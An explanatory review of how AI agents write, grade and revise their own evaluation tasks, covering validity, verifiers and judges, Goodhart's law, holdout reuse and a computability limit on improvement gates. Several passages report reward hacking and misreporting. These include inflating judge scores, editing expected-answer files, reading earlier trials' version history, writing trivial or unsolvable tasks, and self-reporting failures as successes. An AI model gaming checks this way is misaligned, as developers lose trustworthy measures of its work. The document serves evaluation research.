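# How AI agents write and check their own evaluation tasks and success criteria

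## Objectives, tasks and checks: how an agent tests itself

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It observes a situation, acts through a tool such as a browser or a command line, looks at the result and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. Testing an agent requires tasks and a way to tell success from failure. People used to supply these, but agents now do part of the work, writing tests for other agents and for themselves. Developers use the results to compare agents, train them and decide which changes to keep.

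Cost is a large part of the reason for having agents write their own tests. According to *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts usually write the tasks or maintain the software that generates them, and each new field needs its own experts. But an agent can write a faulty test without noticing, and any agent that trains on the test then learns the fault. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that a system gets "better" only according to some evaluator, and traces the failures of self-improving systems to that dependence.

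In an invented example, an office assistant built on a language model handles expense claims at a small company. An employee claims €52 for a taxi. The travel policy, dated March, requires a manager's approval for any taxi above €40 and includes a clause giving it precedence over later notices for all travel claims. A general spending notice, dated June, waives approval below €60. The assistant compares the dates, applies the June notice and pays the claim. It should have followed the March policy and asked the manager.

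The company's *objective* is to have claims settled under the rule in force. A *construct* is an ability or behaviour that a test-maker sets out to measure. In this case, it is the ability that failed, which was working out which of two conflicting documents applies. A test has *validity* to the degree that evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct.

Real agents make mistakes of this sort. Luo and colleagues give nearly the same habit, choosing between conflicting sources by timestamp, as an example of what they look for in records of a model's work. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a trial in which five agents received identical tool responses with planted faults. Every agent did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data; the strongest agent overall handled 29 of 40 such cases and the weakest 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five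 gave the 2011 census figure. Such faults produce no error message, so an ordinary test in which all the tools work correctly will miss them.

### Four jobs

An *author*, which papers also call a proposer or challenger, turns the failure into a new task. The *solver* is the agent that attempts it. One model can play both roles.

The author has to decide what general behaviour the failure was an example of. "Misread the taxi limit" is too narrow, since only a copy of the same claim would reproduce it, and "reasoned badly" is too vague to design a task from. Luo and colleagues propose that a description is at the right level if a reader who has never seen the original task could use it to construct a different one that provokes the same behaviour. "Goes by the date when two documents conflict" passes this test. A new task could concern a warehouse where a newer shift memo contradicts an older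 safety rule that stays in force until the safety officer withdraws it. Just replacing the taxi with a train and €40 with €45 would give the solver nothing new to work out.

New tasks also test the explanation of the failure. If the assistant really does choose the newer document, it should fail where the older one governs and succeed where the newer one does. If it fails in both cases, something else is wrong with it. The system in *ProbeAgent* (2026) similarly turns explanations of failed runs into new executable tasks, then groups the failures it finds by cause. Using both kinds of case also keeps an assistant from getting full marks by always picking the older document. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same problem with web search, where testing only whether an agent searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

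The next job is to check that the task is sound, meaning that a competent solver can pass it and an incompetent one cannot. Anthropic's guide recommends a *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every check, and asks that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a given attempt. For tasks on a computer desktop, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) replaces such advice with three conditions that a program can test. Write e(s) for the score that the check gives to a final state s. Then

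- e(s₀) = 0 for the starting state s₀, where nobody has done anything yet;
- e(s⁺) = 1 for a correctly solved state s⁺;
- e(s⁻) < 1 for every near miss s⁻ that the system generates.

In the expense case, the untouched claim must score 0 and a claim waiting for the manager's approval must score 1. A claim that the assistant refused outright, or put on hold without telling the manager, must score less than 1. If any of these conditions fails, the system rewrites the check, and after two failed rewrites it discards the task. An automatic test like this, which accepts or rejects a candidate, is called a *gate*.

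All three conditions can hold for a bad task. Suppose the author wrongly treats the later document as always overriding the earlier one. It will write a reference solution that pays the €52 and a check that accepts the payment, so the solution will pass. Chen and colleagues call the general pattern a self-confirming loop, in which a model that evaluates its own work tends to make the same errors in both roles. A gate of this kind is therefore much better at catching broken checks than misunderstandings.

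A second sign that a task may be faulty is that strong agents always fail it. If frontier models fail all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed without cheating, and finds that reviewers had rejected many of them for ambiguity, duplication, faulty checks or results that varied by chance. Such faults can greatly lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991. After the faults were repaired and the agent was given fewer constraints, the score was 95%.

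Once the task is ready, it needs a way to tell whether a run succeeded. One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Its *transcript* is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and its *outcome* is the state the agent left behind. The two can differ. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A *verifier* is a program that decides whether the agent did the task, here perhaps by looking up the claim's status. A *judge* is a language model that grades an answer or a transcript, often by applying a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, one criterion at a time. For the expense assistant, a rubric might give half the marks for following the right document, a third for citing the sentence that establishes which document takes precedence, and the rest for telling the employee what happens next.

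Verifiers are cheap to run and repeatable but narrow, while judges cover more ground but make errors of their own. Chen and colleagues rank the signals from highest to lowest: formal proof checkers, tests that run code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. Demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked signals, though they present this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. An agent that builds its own grader can also end up with a lower-ranked signal than it intended. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents planned sensible rubrics about meaning and then wrote code that counted keywords. Such a grader would pass any expense answer containing the word "supersedes". Graders can also reject good answers. Opus 4.5 "failed" an airline task after it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better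 than the expected answer.

The test author's last job is to revise the test. After some rounds of improvement, the assistant may pass every task, and the test then shows little about further progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines this *saturation* as the point where scores approach the observed ceiling and statistics can no longer tell the top models apart. The test's author can respond by changing the rubric or the mix of tasks, for example by using three documents instead of two, or a precedence clause that covers only some claims. Either change makes this month's 80% hard to compare with last month's, unless the developers keep an *anchor set*, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels that every version of the test or judge has to grade.

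Revision can miss a problem that Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, in which the goal stops being worth pursuing even though the loop still has honest grading, varied tasks and steady progress. For example, if the company merges its two policies into one, the assistant may keep getting better at handling a dispute that no longer arises, and nothing the loop measures will show this.

### Three uses of a self-made test

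Developers who want to *measure* agents need tasks hard enough to separate them. If every leading agent passes a task, it cannot rank them. A task that every current agent fails cannot rank them either, but it can show the next agent's progress if it is hard for the right reason. Solved tasks are still useful in a regression suite, where a fall from nearly 100% warns that something has broken. Repeated trials matter in both settings, because an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time, and the staff who rely on the expense assistant will care about the lower figure.

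*Training* instead calls for tasks that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times, scores every attempt 1 or 0, and makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that beat the group's average. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) explains that when all attempts score the same, each one equals the average, so the model learns nothing from a task that still used the full computation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure that the method can contrast. If k of G attempts succeed, there are k(G − k) such pairs. With eight attempts, that makes 16 pairs when half succeed, 7 when one succeeds, and none when all or none do. The paper presents this count as an intuition and bases its case for a success rate near 50% on experiments. Acceptance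 rules for training tasks follow the same logic. Luo and colleagues, for instance, count a task as usable only if the model to be trained solves it between one and four times in six.

An impossible-looking expense puzzle can thus be a good addition to a benchmark and worthless as training material for the same assistant.

A self-made test can also determine whether a change is kept. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's numerical weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. Training changes the weights, but many other improvements change only the scaffold. An example is a new line in the assistant's instructions telling it to look for a statement of precedence before it compares dates. The developers then need to know whether the line helped.

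Comparing the new runs with the old failures would make the new instruction look better than it is. Suppose the assistant gets such claims right half the time, by luck. The recorded failures are the unlucky half, so a second attempt would succeed on about half of them even if the new instruction did nothing. The procedure in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) avoids this by rerunning both the old and the changed agent on every evaluation task, with fresh, independent trials. Ren and colleagues add that developers should look for regressions on tasks the agent used to solve. They also warn against letting one agent both propose and accept changes, and against reporting final results with the same judge that guided the changes, since the agent will have adapted to that judge's quirks.

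### Goodhart's law and the two sides of gaming

In all these uses, an agent works to raise a number, called its *proxy score* because it stands in for the objective. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To check whether the proxy score still reflects the objective, developers compare it with a *reference score* from a stronger or independent source, which papers also call a gold score.

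*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. Sometimes the proxy is only loosely related to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In other cases, the relation holds over the ordinary range but fails beyond it. For example, an ordinary expense answer that cites a precedence clause probably comes from an assistant that read the documents. But an assistant trained hard on a rubric that rewards citations may cite a clause in every answer, relevant or not.

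*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures this effect in a legal reasoning model trained on surface features of its text. Over about 15,000 gradings, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, so the training curve alone would have suggested steady success, but the reference score stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy score averaged 1.02 and the reference score averaged 0.03.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the task. Some researchers use a stricter definition, under which optimising the proxy (the measured score) must also lower performance on the true goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this definition to Skalse and colleagues. The legal model meets only the broader definition, because its reference score stayed flat. Neither definition requires an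 intention to cheat. In its summary of the literature, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes the gap between the proxy and the true goal to the proxy itself, and reports that the gap widens as optimisation pressure increases.

Wang and colleagues order the ways a solver can exploit a check by depth, from surface features to the surrounding machinery. The expense assistant could write longer and more confident explanations because the judge scores them higher. It could guess the document and make up a reason afterwards, or learn which phrases a particular judge always accepts. With access to the right folder, it could edit the file of expected answers. Openings can also be accidental, as when Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for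 coding agents, blocks several of these exploits. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source, runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score, and gives zero if the tests fail to run. Where the official tests are public, it adds altered versions with answers the agent has never seen.

Task authors also have scores to raise, most clearly in *self-play*, where a model writes tasks for itself and learns from attempting them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula: the author's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, provided that s is neither 0 nor 1. Because the solver is rewarded for success and the author for difficulty, the author has an incentive to write tasks that the solver can pass only by luck. Other systems give the highest reward for medium difficulty. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) considers the formula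 1 − 2|v − 0.5|, where v is the solver's success rate, and warns that an author can raise this reward with ill-posed or unsolvable tasks.

In the expense case, suppose the author writes two conflicting policies, doesn't say which one governs, and picks the "right" answer by tossing a coin. The solver will be right about half the time, so v = 0.5 and the author earns the maximum of 1 for a task that contains nothing to learn. *Skill Self-Play* uses a gate that rewards the author only for well-formed tasks, but a check of form alone would let this task through. A better remedy is available for programming tasks, though not for company policies, because a computer can work out the correct answer by running code. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a setup in which the author supplies a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output, so the author doesn't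 choose the answer.

An agent that gains from passing its own test, for instance because a change is accepted only if it passes, has an incentive to write trivial tasks, such as one that checks whether the assistant wrote a decision but not which decision it wrote. It can also reuse an old task with new names, since the difficulty is already known and the task already provokes the known failure. Luo and colleagues therefore reject such copies outright, along with tasks that nobody can solve and tasks that leak their answers. *G-Zero* (2026) guards against two related tricks in open-ended writing tasks. It rewards the task writer more the further a hint shifts the solver's response, so the task writer could inflate that shift with padding or keep repeating one productive question. To prevent this, the system penalizes length and near-duplicates.

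Several kinds of evidence show how well agents do these jobs. Proofs and measurement theory establish what follows from stated assumptions, but they cannot show that a real system meets those assumptions. A working system shows that agents can build and check tests in a certain way, but it seldom shows how those tests compare with others. Scored trials compare tests under equal conditions. Training and search experiments can show whether an agent that uses tests it made itself improves on an independent measure. Audits of real runs and published claims reveal unexpected failures, but they usually lack a control group that would isolate the cause.

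## What proof and statistics say about accepting a result as success

Suppose the expense assistant has just handled the €52 taxi claim. Before anyone calculates a pass rate, someone has to decide whether this run succeeded, and some kinds of evidence show that much more reliably than others.

### Evidence from a single run

The strongest evidence is a formal proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Chen and colleagues' survey puts proof checkers at the top of its hierarchy because a system that keeps only proved improvements can run indefinitely without accepting a false one. For the assistant, a proof might establish that its payment code never releases a taxi claim above €40 without a manager's approval. That would cover every possible claim, including those nobody thought to test. However, the proof applies only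 to the rule as written for the checker, so, like the gates described earlier, it cannot show that the rule's author misread the policies.

The next kind of check is an executed test, in which a program runs the assistant's code on a chosen set of claims and checks the results. The code can pass on thirty test claims and still fail on the thirty-first, such as a fare in Swiss francs. Chen and colleagues add that agents eventually game any fixed benchmark.

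Their hierarchy has no separate place for two checks that are common in agent tests: inspecting the final state and comparing an answer with a stored reference. Both fit best just below executed tests, because a program does the checking but examines only the end of the run. A final-state check would pass the taxi claim because it is waiting for approval, even if the assistant had first paid it and then reversed the payment. A comparison with a reference answer can show even less. An assistant that guesses between "pay" and "ask the manager" will be right half the time. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in training, where keeping every attempt that reached the correct answer also keeps lucky guesses with faulty reasoning.

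A judge that reads the whole transcript can detect both the reversed payment and the lucky guess, but it is less reliable. Early work cited in the survey found that judges agreed with people about 80% of the time and favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A judge also depends on what the transcript contains, so it may well accept a plausible reason that the assistant gives for a guess.

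The agent's own report is the weakest evidence, because the model that made a mistake is also the one assessing it. The survey describes systems that reported failures as successes when their reward depended on completing the task. It also describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and the changes were mostly rewording. When the models received a single outside check in the third round, they started making substantive changes again.

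This ranking shows how far to trust each kind of evidence on a given question, but the most trustworthy kind is available for the fewest questions. No program can prove that the assistant's note to the employee was clear, so a judge will have to grade the note. But if the database shows that the assistant paid the claim, a judge's favourable reading of the transcript shouldn't outweigh that record.

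### How much a few runs can show

Suppose a final-state check grades each run correctly, and the assistant passes six runs out of six. An agent with a true pass rate of p has probability p⁶ of doing this. When p = 0.61, that probability is about 5%, so six straight passes support only a true pass rate above about 61%, at one-sided 95% confidence. In general, n passes out of n support a rate above 0.05^(1/n). Supporting a rate above 90% takes 29 straight passes, and supporting one above 95% takes 59.

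The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the claims resemble those the company receives. Six runs of the same taxi claim provide evidence about that claim but very little about hotel claims.

Choosing the agent with the highest score also tends to overstate how good that agent is. If 20 equally good versions of the assistant each pass half of 50 tasks in expectation, chance moves each score by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top version would score about 63%. On 50 new tasks, it would fall back to about 50%. A larger test reduces this error. With 500 tasks, the top version would score about 54%.

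Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what the same effect does to a loop that keeps changing an agent. In their model, none of the proposed changes helps, and the loop accepts a change whenever its score beats the current agent's. The first proposal wins with probability 1/2, the second sets a new record with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes after N proposals is

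1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. A record of six accepted improvements is thus about what a completely useless loop would produce in a thousand attempts. After 99 proposals the measured score has risen by about 2.5 standard deviations. On the 50-task test, that would look like a gain of nearly 18 points.

Real loops should usually do better than this. The model assumes that errors in different scores are independent, but two versions of an agent that take the same test get lucky or unlucky on many of the same tasks. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore offer the figures as a reference point, not a bound. Developers can measure the false gain directly by running their loop with shuffled feedback. They can also test the final agent on tasks that weren't used to choose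 it. Only 60% of the 90 self-improvement studies in the same paper's census report doing this second check.

### Errors in the grader

More runs do not help if the grader is wrong, and many of the answers that even a fairly accurate grader accepts can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are right, and the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same grader accepts 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so only 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

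The same thing happens with training tasks that an agent writes to be hard for the solver, so the hardest tasks would have the least reliable labels. Luo and colleagues set a lower limit of one success in six attempts and an upper limit of four in six. At the lower limit, 21% of the answers that this verifier accepts would be wrong, compared with under 3% at the upper limit.

A second grader can help a great deal, if it makes different mistakes. Let two judges each err on 10% of cases. Both err on the same case with probability

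p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, this is 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5%. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of the 900 wrong answers above, and an answer needs both votes. One judge alone would let through 90. Two independent judges would let through 9, and two correlated ones about 50.

Two judges are especially likely to make correlated errors when they are copies of one model, but different models can make them too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden exact-match check stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same false answers. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, though the robot never completed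 the target task.

They derive a simple formula for what shared errors do to a final audit. Let b be the judge's systematic bias in favour of an agent, for example because the agent writes long explanations. Let λ measure how much of that bias the auditor shares, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. If the auditor's other errors average out, the audit overstates the true gain by

λ × (b for the final agent − b for the first agent).

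Suppose ten accepted changes to the expense assistant each raise the judge's bias by 1 point, and the auditor shares half of that bias. The audit will then show 5 points of false improvement, even on new claims. To estimate λ, the developers need some labels from a source whose errors are unrelated to b, such as an executable check, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or an anchor set.

### Using one test set many times

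Selection would do little harm if every decision used new tasks, but new tasks cost money, so developers often reuse the same test set after every change. The agent that proposes changes can then learn from the scores. Suppose the assistant fails three test claims that all happen to involve airports. The agent may add a rule about airports that helps with those three claims but not with claims in general. Correcting for the number of changes tried won't fix this, because the scores have already influenced which changes the agent proposes.

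*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing holdout data, meaning data kept aside for checking, can make a useless classifier look accurate. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that were slightly correlated with the label, in the same direction, in both sets, and built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each attribute had matched the labels slightly too often by chance, and the vote combined those chance matches.

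The remedies limit how much information the agent gets from the test set. If the agent receives k bits of feedback, that feedback can take at most 2ᵏ forms. Dwork and colleagues show that a guarantee that fails with probability β for each form fails overall with probability at most 2ᵏβ. Ten accept-or-reject answers can take 1,024 forms, while a single list of which of 50 tasks the agent passed can take 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

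Their *reusable holdout* works through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only by asking the algorithm questions, such as what share of claims a new version handles correctly. Thresholdout computes the answer on both sets and then does one of two things:

- If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that they are close.
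- If they are further apart than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The threshold also varies at random. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics while revealing almost nothing about any one record. This noise allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% on the coin-toss data, and the analyst still found a good classifier when the researchers planted 20 informative attributes. But the researchers used lower settings than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover the demonstration.

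In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a different rule for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and watch a public leaderboard. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin; otherwise, the team sees its previous best again. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, a team can see only about a hundred new scores, however often it submits. For k submissions and n test examples, the leaderboard's largest error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Under the method used by the competition site Kaggle, which mainly limited how often teams could submit, the error can grow with √k.

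This guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if a participant has M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes about M/ε³ test examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten copies of an agent that query a test separately and pool what they learn are equivalent to a team with ten accounts, so the test would need roughly ten times as many tasks.

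In practice, people seem to overfit less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite later studies of Kaggle and of the image benchmark ImageNet that found similar results. It's unclear how far these findings apply to automated loops, which can try many more changes than a human team.

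### REUSE: a guarantee for every accepted change

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to self-improving agents. In each round, their procedure, REUSE, compares several candidates with the current agent and promotes at most one to replace it. The agent that proposes changes must learn nothing about the test except which candidate, if any, REUSE promoted. The test set must also be independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement on the kind of task the test set samples.

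To compare two agents, REUSE runs both on the same tasks and counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate wins 15 of 20 such tasks, the result would meet the usual 5% standard for a single comparison, because a fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 20 tosses only 2.1% of the time.

REUSE asks for more, because it has to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have led to this comparison. With K candidates per round and p promotions before round t, there are C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with promotions. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

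δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹].

Half of this error allowance goes to the coin-toss test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates, the test's p-value in the first round must be below 0.08%. Fifteen wins out of 20 are no longer enough, but 18 are. By round ten, after two promotions, there are 2,304 possible sequences. Even 20 wins out of 20 would then fall short, and it would take 30 out of 30.

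A candidate can't meet such a standard on a small test. If the test has 100 tasks and the two agents disagree on ten of them, the candidate will fail in the first round even if it wins all ten. The allowance is larger if the developers use other data to choose one candidate before using the test, since K is then 1.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the task of classifying forest types. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates in each, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each method. They counted a promotion as false if it failed to raise accuracy on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives the results for five of the eight methods, with gains in percentage points.

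| Rule for promotion | False promotions, 2,000-example test | Gain, 2,000-example test | Gain, 10,000-example test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Highest score wins, proposals start from one of the four best versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
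| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in false promotions "from up to 20.7% to 0%", is correct. The 20.7% is the worst result of any method, 89 out of 429 in the second row. But as with six passes out of six, finding no false promotions in 97 doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the promotions were independent, it would support only a rate below about 3%. Another 317 promotions, under 11 settings of REUSE, also included no false ones.

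False promotions did little damage to the final classifier. The simple rule of promoting the highest scorer led to almost exactly the same gain as REUSE, although nearly a fifth of its promotions were false. But REUSE also gave a trustworthy record of progress. With the smaller test set, the final gain measured on the reused test was 0.43 points too high under the simple rule and 0.05 points too high under REUSE.

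Like REUSE, the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that divides the 5% equally among all possible comparisons, had no false promotions. It made much less progress than REUSE with the small test set but nearly matched it with the large one. REUSE's advantage seems to come largely from using the test set sparingly. It first screened changes on 20,000 development examples, and in follow-up runs it used the test set only about four times in 200 rounds. A variant that used it every round also had no false promotions, but averaged only one promotion per run with the small test set. These results come from one classification problem, and Sun and colleagues name coding agents as a next step.

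### A limit from computability theory

The statistical methods assume that running an agent on a task produces a score. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if "better" depends on everything a program might do, however long it runs. They treat an agent as a program p and give it a simple true score, J(p), which is 1 if p eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

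A gate V takes the current agent p and a candidate q, and must always stop with a decision. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only candidates with J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it accepts every such candidate. No gate is both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

The proof starts with an agent p that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and builds a candidate q that does the following:

1. It runs the gate V on p and on q itself.
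2. If V accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. In the expense example, q would be a new version of the assistant that contains a copy of the company's gate. It would handle claims correctly if the gate would reject it, and pay every claim if the gate would accept it.

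A gate can be made sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. A more useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. REUSE makes a similar compromise by limiting the chance of a false promotion without guaranteeing that it will find every improvement. For this reason, and because REUSE deals only with scores that a program can compute, the theorem doesn't contradict its guarantee.

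Several ways around the theorem fail. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret stops an agent from copying its code, but a candidate that defeats it still exists, and an agent that sees enough decisions may learn to predict them. Asking only for one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because Theorem 2 constructs a list with one candidate that is good only if the search does not choose it, followed by copies of the current agent. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, since it isn't a computable procedure.

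Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for a gate that judges one candidate at a time is close to Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what that program computes. Once the current agent is fixed, "does better than the current agent" is such a property. Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, extend the result to searching a list, and give conditions under which guarantees are possible again. They also formalised the three main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

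The theorem rules out a gate that is right about every possible pair of programs, and one specially built program is enough to defeat such a gate. It does not show how often a gate would err on the changes that agents actually propose. Rice's theorem likewise rules out a perfect detector of software bugs, but programmers still find testing worthwhile. The result about gates becomes more relevant when an agent can predict the gate's decisions and benefit from them, though such an agent need not behave like q.

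### What a time limit restores and what it hides

Practical tests have time limits, which restore the guarantees in a weaker form. Suppose the gate allows T steps for each candidate, considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run each candidate for up to T steps and return the first that beats the current agent. By Theorem 3, this search never returns a false improvement and always returns an improvement if the list contains one, where "improvement" now means a higher score within T steps. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate would run out of time and score 0.

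But the score within the time limit can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten but takes too long on each, so it scores 0 in the test. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another:

| Updates accepted | Right within the limit (test score) | Right but too late | Wrong | True score |
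|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's standard, yet the agent ends up half as good as it was. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt at deception. The expense assistant could get worse in the same way if its test stopped after ten minutes. A version that asks the manager and waits a day for a reply would fail every claim that needs approval. An update that answered some of these claims correctly at once would look like an improvement, even if it mishandled others that the old version would eventually have got right.

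The series is invented, so it shows only that such a decline is possible. A test with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss, because the slow correct answers would count again. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a short limit for routine decisions and an occasional test with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the timing of the longer tests.

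## Changing a test without changing what it measures

Suppose the company extends the time limit on the expense assistant's test from ten minutes to a day. The pass rate rises from 70% to 85> because claims that wait for a manager now count as passes, even though the assistant has not improved. After any revision to a test, a score may differ from an earlier one because the agent changed, the test became easier or harder, or the test now measures something else.

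Exam boards have long had this problem, since they write new questions for each sitting. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) notes that people expect scores from successive editions of a test to mean the same thing. The methods exam boards developed also apply to tests that agents write, though some of the assumptions are harder to meet.

### What a score is evidence of

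Developers can sometimes check a test directly against the result they care about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case, where nobody accepts any single outcome or set of tasks as a full definition of the quality the test is meant to measure. The evidence then has to come from a pattern of results.

One of their examples is a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed an exam. This correlation alone is little evidence that the test measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect a different pattern if the test measured ambition.

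If the expense test measures the ability to find the governing document, assistants that do well on it should also do well on the conflicting warehouse memos. Moving the precedence clause from one document to the other should change their answers, but making both documents longer should not. The same predictions should hold for a revised test.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later divided the faults of a test into two kinds. *Construct under-representation* means the test leaves out part of the ability, for example because the older document governs in every task. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something other than that ability affects the scores, such as whether the agent can read a scanned page. A revision can fix one fault and cause the other. For example, adding scanned policies makes the test more like real office work, but some agents will now fail because of the scans.

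Michael Kane (2013) treats validation as an argument for a particular interpretation and use of the scores. For the expense test, the argument goes from the recorded runs to a score, then to the pass rate on all tasks of the same type, then to performance on real claims, and then to a decision to let the assistant pay people. A new rubric affects the step from runs to score, and new tasks affect the steps after it, so the developers can tell where they need new evidence. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) turns the same idea into a rule for agents that rewrite their own code. An edit violates measurement validity if the resulting measurement no longer supports the stated conclusion about its target.

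### Whether a task works the same way for every agent

A test has *measurement invariance* if agents of equal ability have the same chance of passing each task, whatever group they belong to. A task that breaks this condition shows *differential item functioning*. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), test-makers presume that such a task also measures something other than that ability, and they examine it closely.

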